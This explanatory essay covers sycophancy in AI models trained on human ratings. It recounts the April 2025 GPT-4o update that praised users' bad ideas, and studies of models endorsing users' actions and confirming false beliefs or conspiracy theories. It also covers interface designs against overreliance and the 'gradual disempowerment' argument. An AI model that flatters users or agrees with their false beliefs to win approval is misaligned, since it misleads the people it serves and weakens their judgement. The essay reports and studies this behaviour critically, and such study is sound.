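Developers who train a model on human ratings can unintentionally teach it to agree with users who are mistaken. Suppose 62 per cent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user to one that corrects the mistake. The reward model then learns to score agreement slightly higher. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards the highest-scoring answers, so it may learn to agree nearly every time, even with the 38 per cent of people who would have preferred the correction. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at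 Anthropic examined a set of human ratings and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw it three days later. It explained that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought it seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results.

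OpenAI corrected that update quickly, but milder sycophancy is common. In a paper published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran experiments with about 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model. After talking to a sycophantic version, people were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again, so a company can't rely on satisfied users to report the problem. The experiments recorded what people intended to do after a single conversation, so they can't show whether the effect lasts or damages friendships. Models trained to sound warmer are also more likely to go along with a user's false beliefs.

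### Conversations that may weaken judgement

Experiments like these can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Anthropic tried to find out in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Sharma and published in January 2026. The researchers had Claude classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no person had to read them. Claude looked for conversations that could lead someone to form a false picture of reality, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

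| What the conversation might distort | Severe cases |
| --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's elaborate conspiracy theory, or write a complete message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, a service that handles a million conversations a day would still have about 770 severe cases daily.

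In a separate collection of user-rated conversations, users gave the potentially harmful ones more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on a distorted value judgement or followed a script they later regretted. But users who had apparently acted on false beliefs stayed satisfied, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

The study measured the potential for harm, and Anthropic did not follow users afterwards to see whether harm occurred. Claude also judged its own conversations. The researchers could not see what users would have done without help. Someone who asks for a draft because she is tired, for example, may know exactly what she wants to say. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Vulnerable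 people may have started to use Claude more, or users may have become more willing to rate such conversations.

### Designs that keep people thinking

GPT Tutor shows that withholding answers can prevent much of the harm to learning. Withholding them didn't lower practice scores, but teachers had to write solutions and list common mistakes for every problem, and the pupils still learned no more than with books and notes. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards better ways of using the same AI tool. Later test scores rose in four of them, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In another, students who received written advice pasted in fewer questions but did not get higher exam scores.

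Some of the best results for AI tutors depend on close supervision. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils in British secondary schools had sessions either with a human tutor or with LearnLM, a model trained for teaching that tends to ask questions instead of giving answers. Pupils taught by LearnLM did at least as well on every measure of learning as those taught by humans. A human tutor had reviewed each of LearnLM's messages, so the trial doesn't show how well it would teach alone or how much money a school would save by using it.

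An interface can make adults think about a decision before they see the machine's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to make meals lower in carbohydrates by swapping ingredients, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. One version of the interface made people choose before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they asked.

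These designs reduced overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when one's own judgement would have been better. They reduced it more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the designs helped mainly people who enjoy thinking hard. The delays would also add up to 20 minutes a day for a doctor who makes 40 decisions. Knowledge at Wharton suggests a similar wait before pupils see a hint, or a limit on how many hints they can request.

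A system could instead show how sure it is, so that people know which answers to check more carefully. This works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Out of 100 answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 should be correct. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions using an AI search tool. When some of its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some of its wrong answers, and such wording can't help with errors the system makes confidently.

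Shneiderman recommends that AI systems keep an activity log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that people can find out what went wrong after a failure. Users do not have to attend to the log while the system is running, but it cannot protect the first patient the system harms.

Companies may hesitate to adopt the designs that best protect users' judgement. A developer that chooses between versions by user ratings will tend to drop the one that makes people wait or tells them they are wrong. Hospitals and schools are better placed to insist on such designs, because they buy the system for other people and can measure whether doctors miss fewer cases or students learn more.

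### Many small acts of delegation

Better designs address the risk that one person relies too much on one system. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 1,500 risks from existing lists and separates overreliance from the loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI. People can lose influence by handing over decisions even if each choice to delegate is sensible.

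*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have influence beyond their formal rights because economies, governments and cultures have always depended on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them, so people can exert influence by striking, emigrating, refusing orders or no longer listening. If AI systems can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions can manage without people's cooperation, and people lose that influence.

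People can lose control even if every AI system obeys them. A company replaces its analysts with AI because its rivals have done so, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. Each change makes others more likely. Companies that depend less on workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to voters. By the time people object, they may no longer understand the institutions well enough to change them, and the institutions may no longer need the work or taxes that people could withhold.

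The main objection is that people with capable and honest AI assistants would see a loss of control coming and stop it. They would still own property and vote, and their assistants could warn them that a policy was weakening their position. Pensioners in most rich countries do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their support. On this view, if AI systems reliably do what their users want, people will also keep control of institutions.

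Kulveit and colleagues reply that good advice does not solve coordination problems. Even if everyone's assistant has explained the danger, a company that keeps its human analysts on principle may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down may fear its neighbours. The example of pensioners is also less reassuring than it looks, because their governments still depend on workers, many of whom are the pensioners' children. But their argument depends on governments being unable to agree on limits, and governments have sometimes agreed on them despite competitive pressure, as with child labour and some kinds of weapon.

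Nobody can test the whole argument yet, because it concerns a society in which AI does nearly all the work, but researchers can study parts of it now. Some political scientists argue that governments that rely on oil revenue are less accountable because they need less from taxpayers, though others dispute how general the pattern is. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that come to depend on taxes from a few AI companies should respond less to their voters than similar governments that still mainly tax wages.
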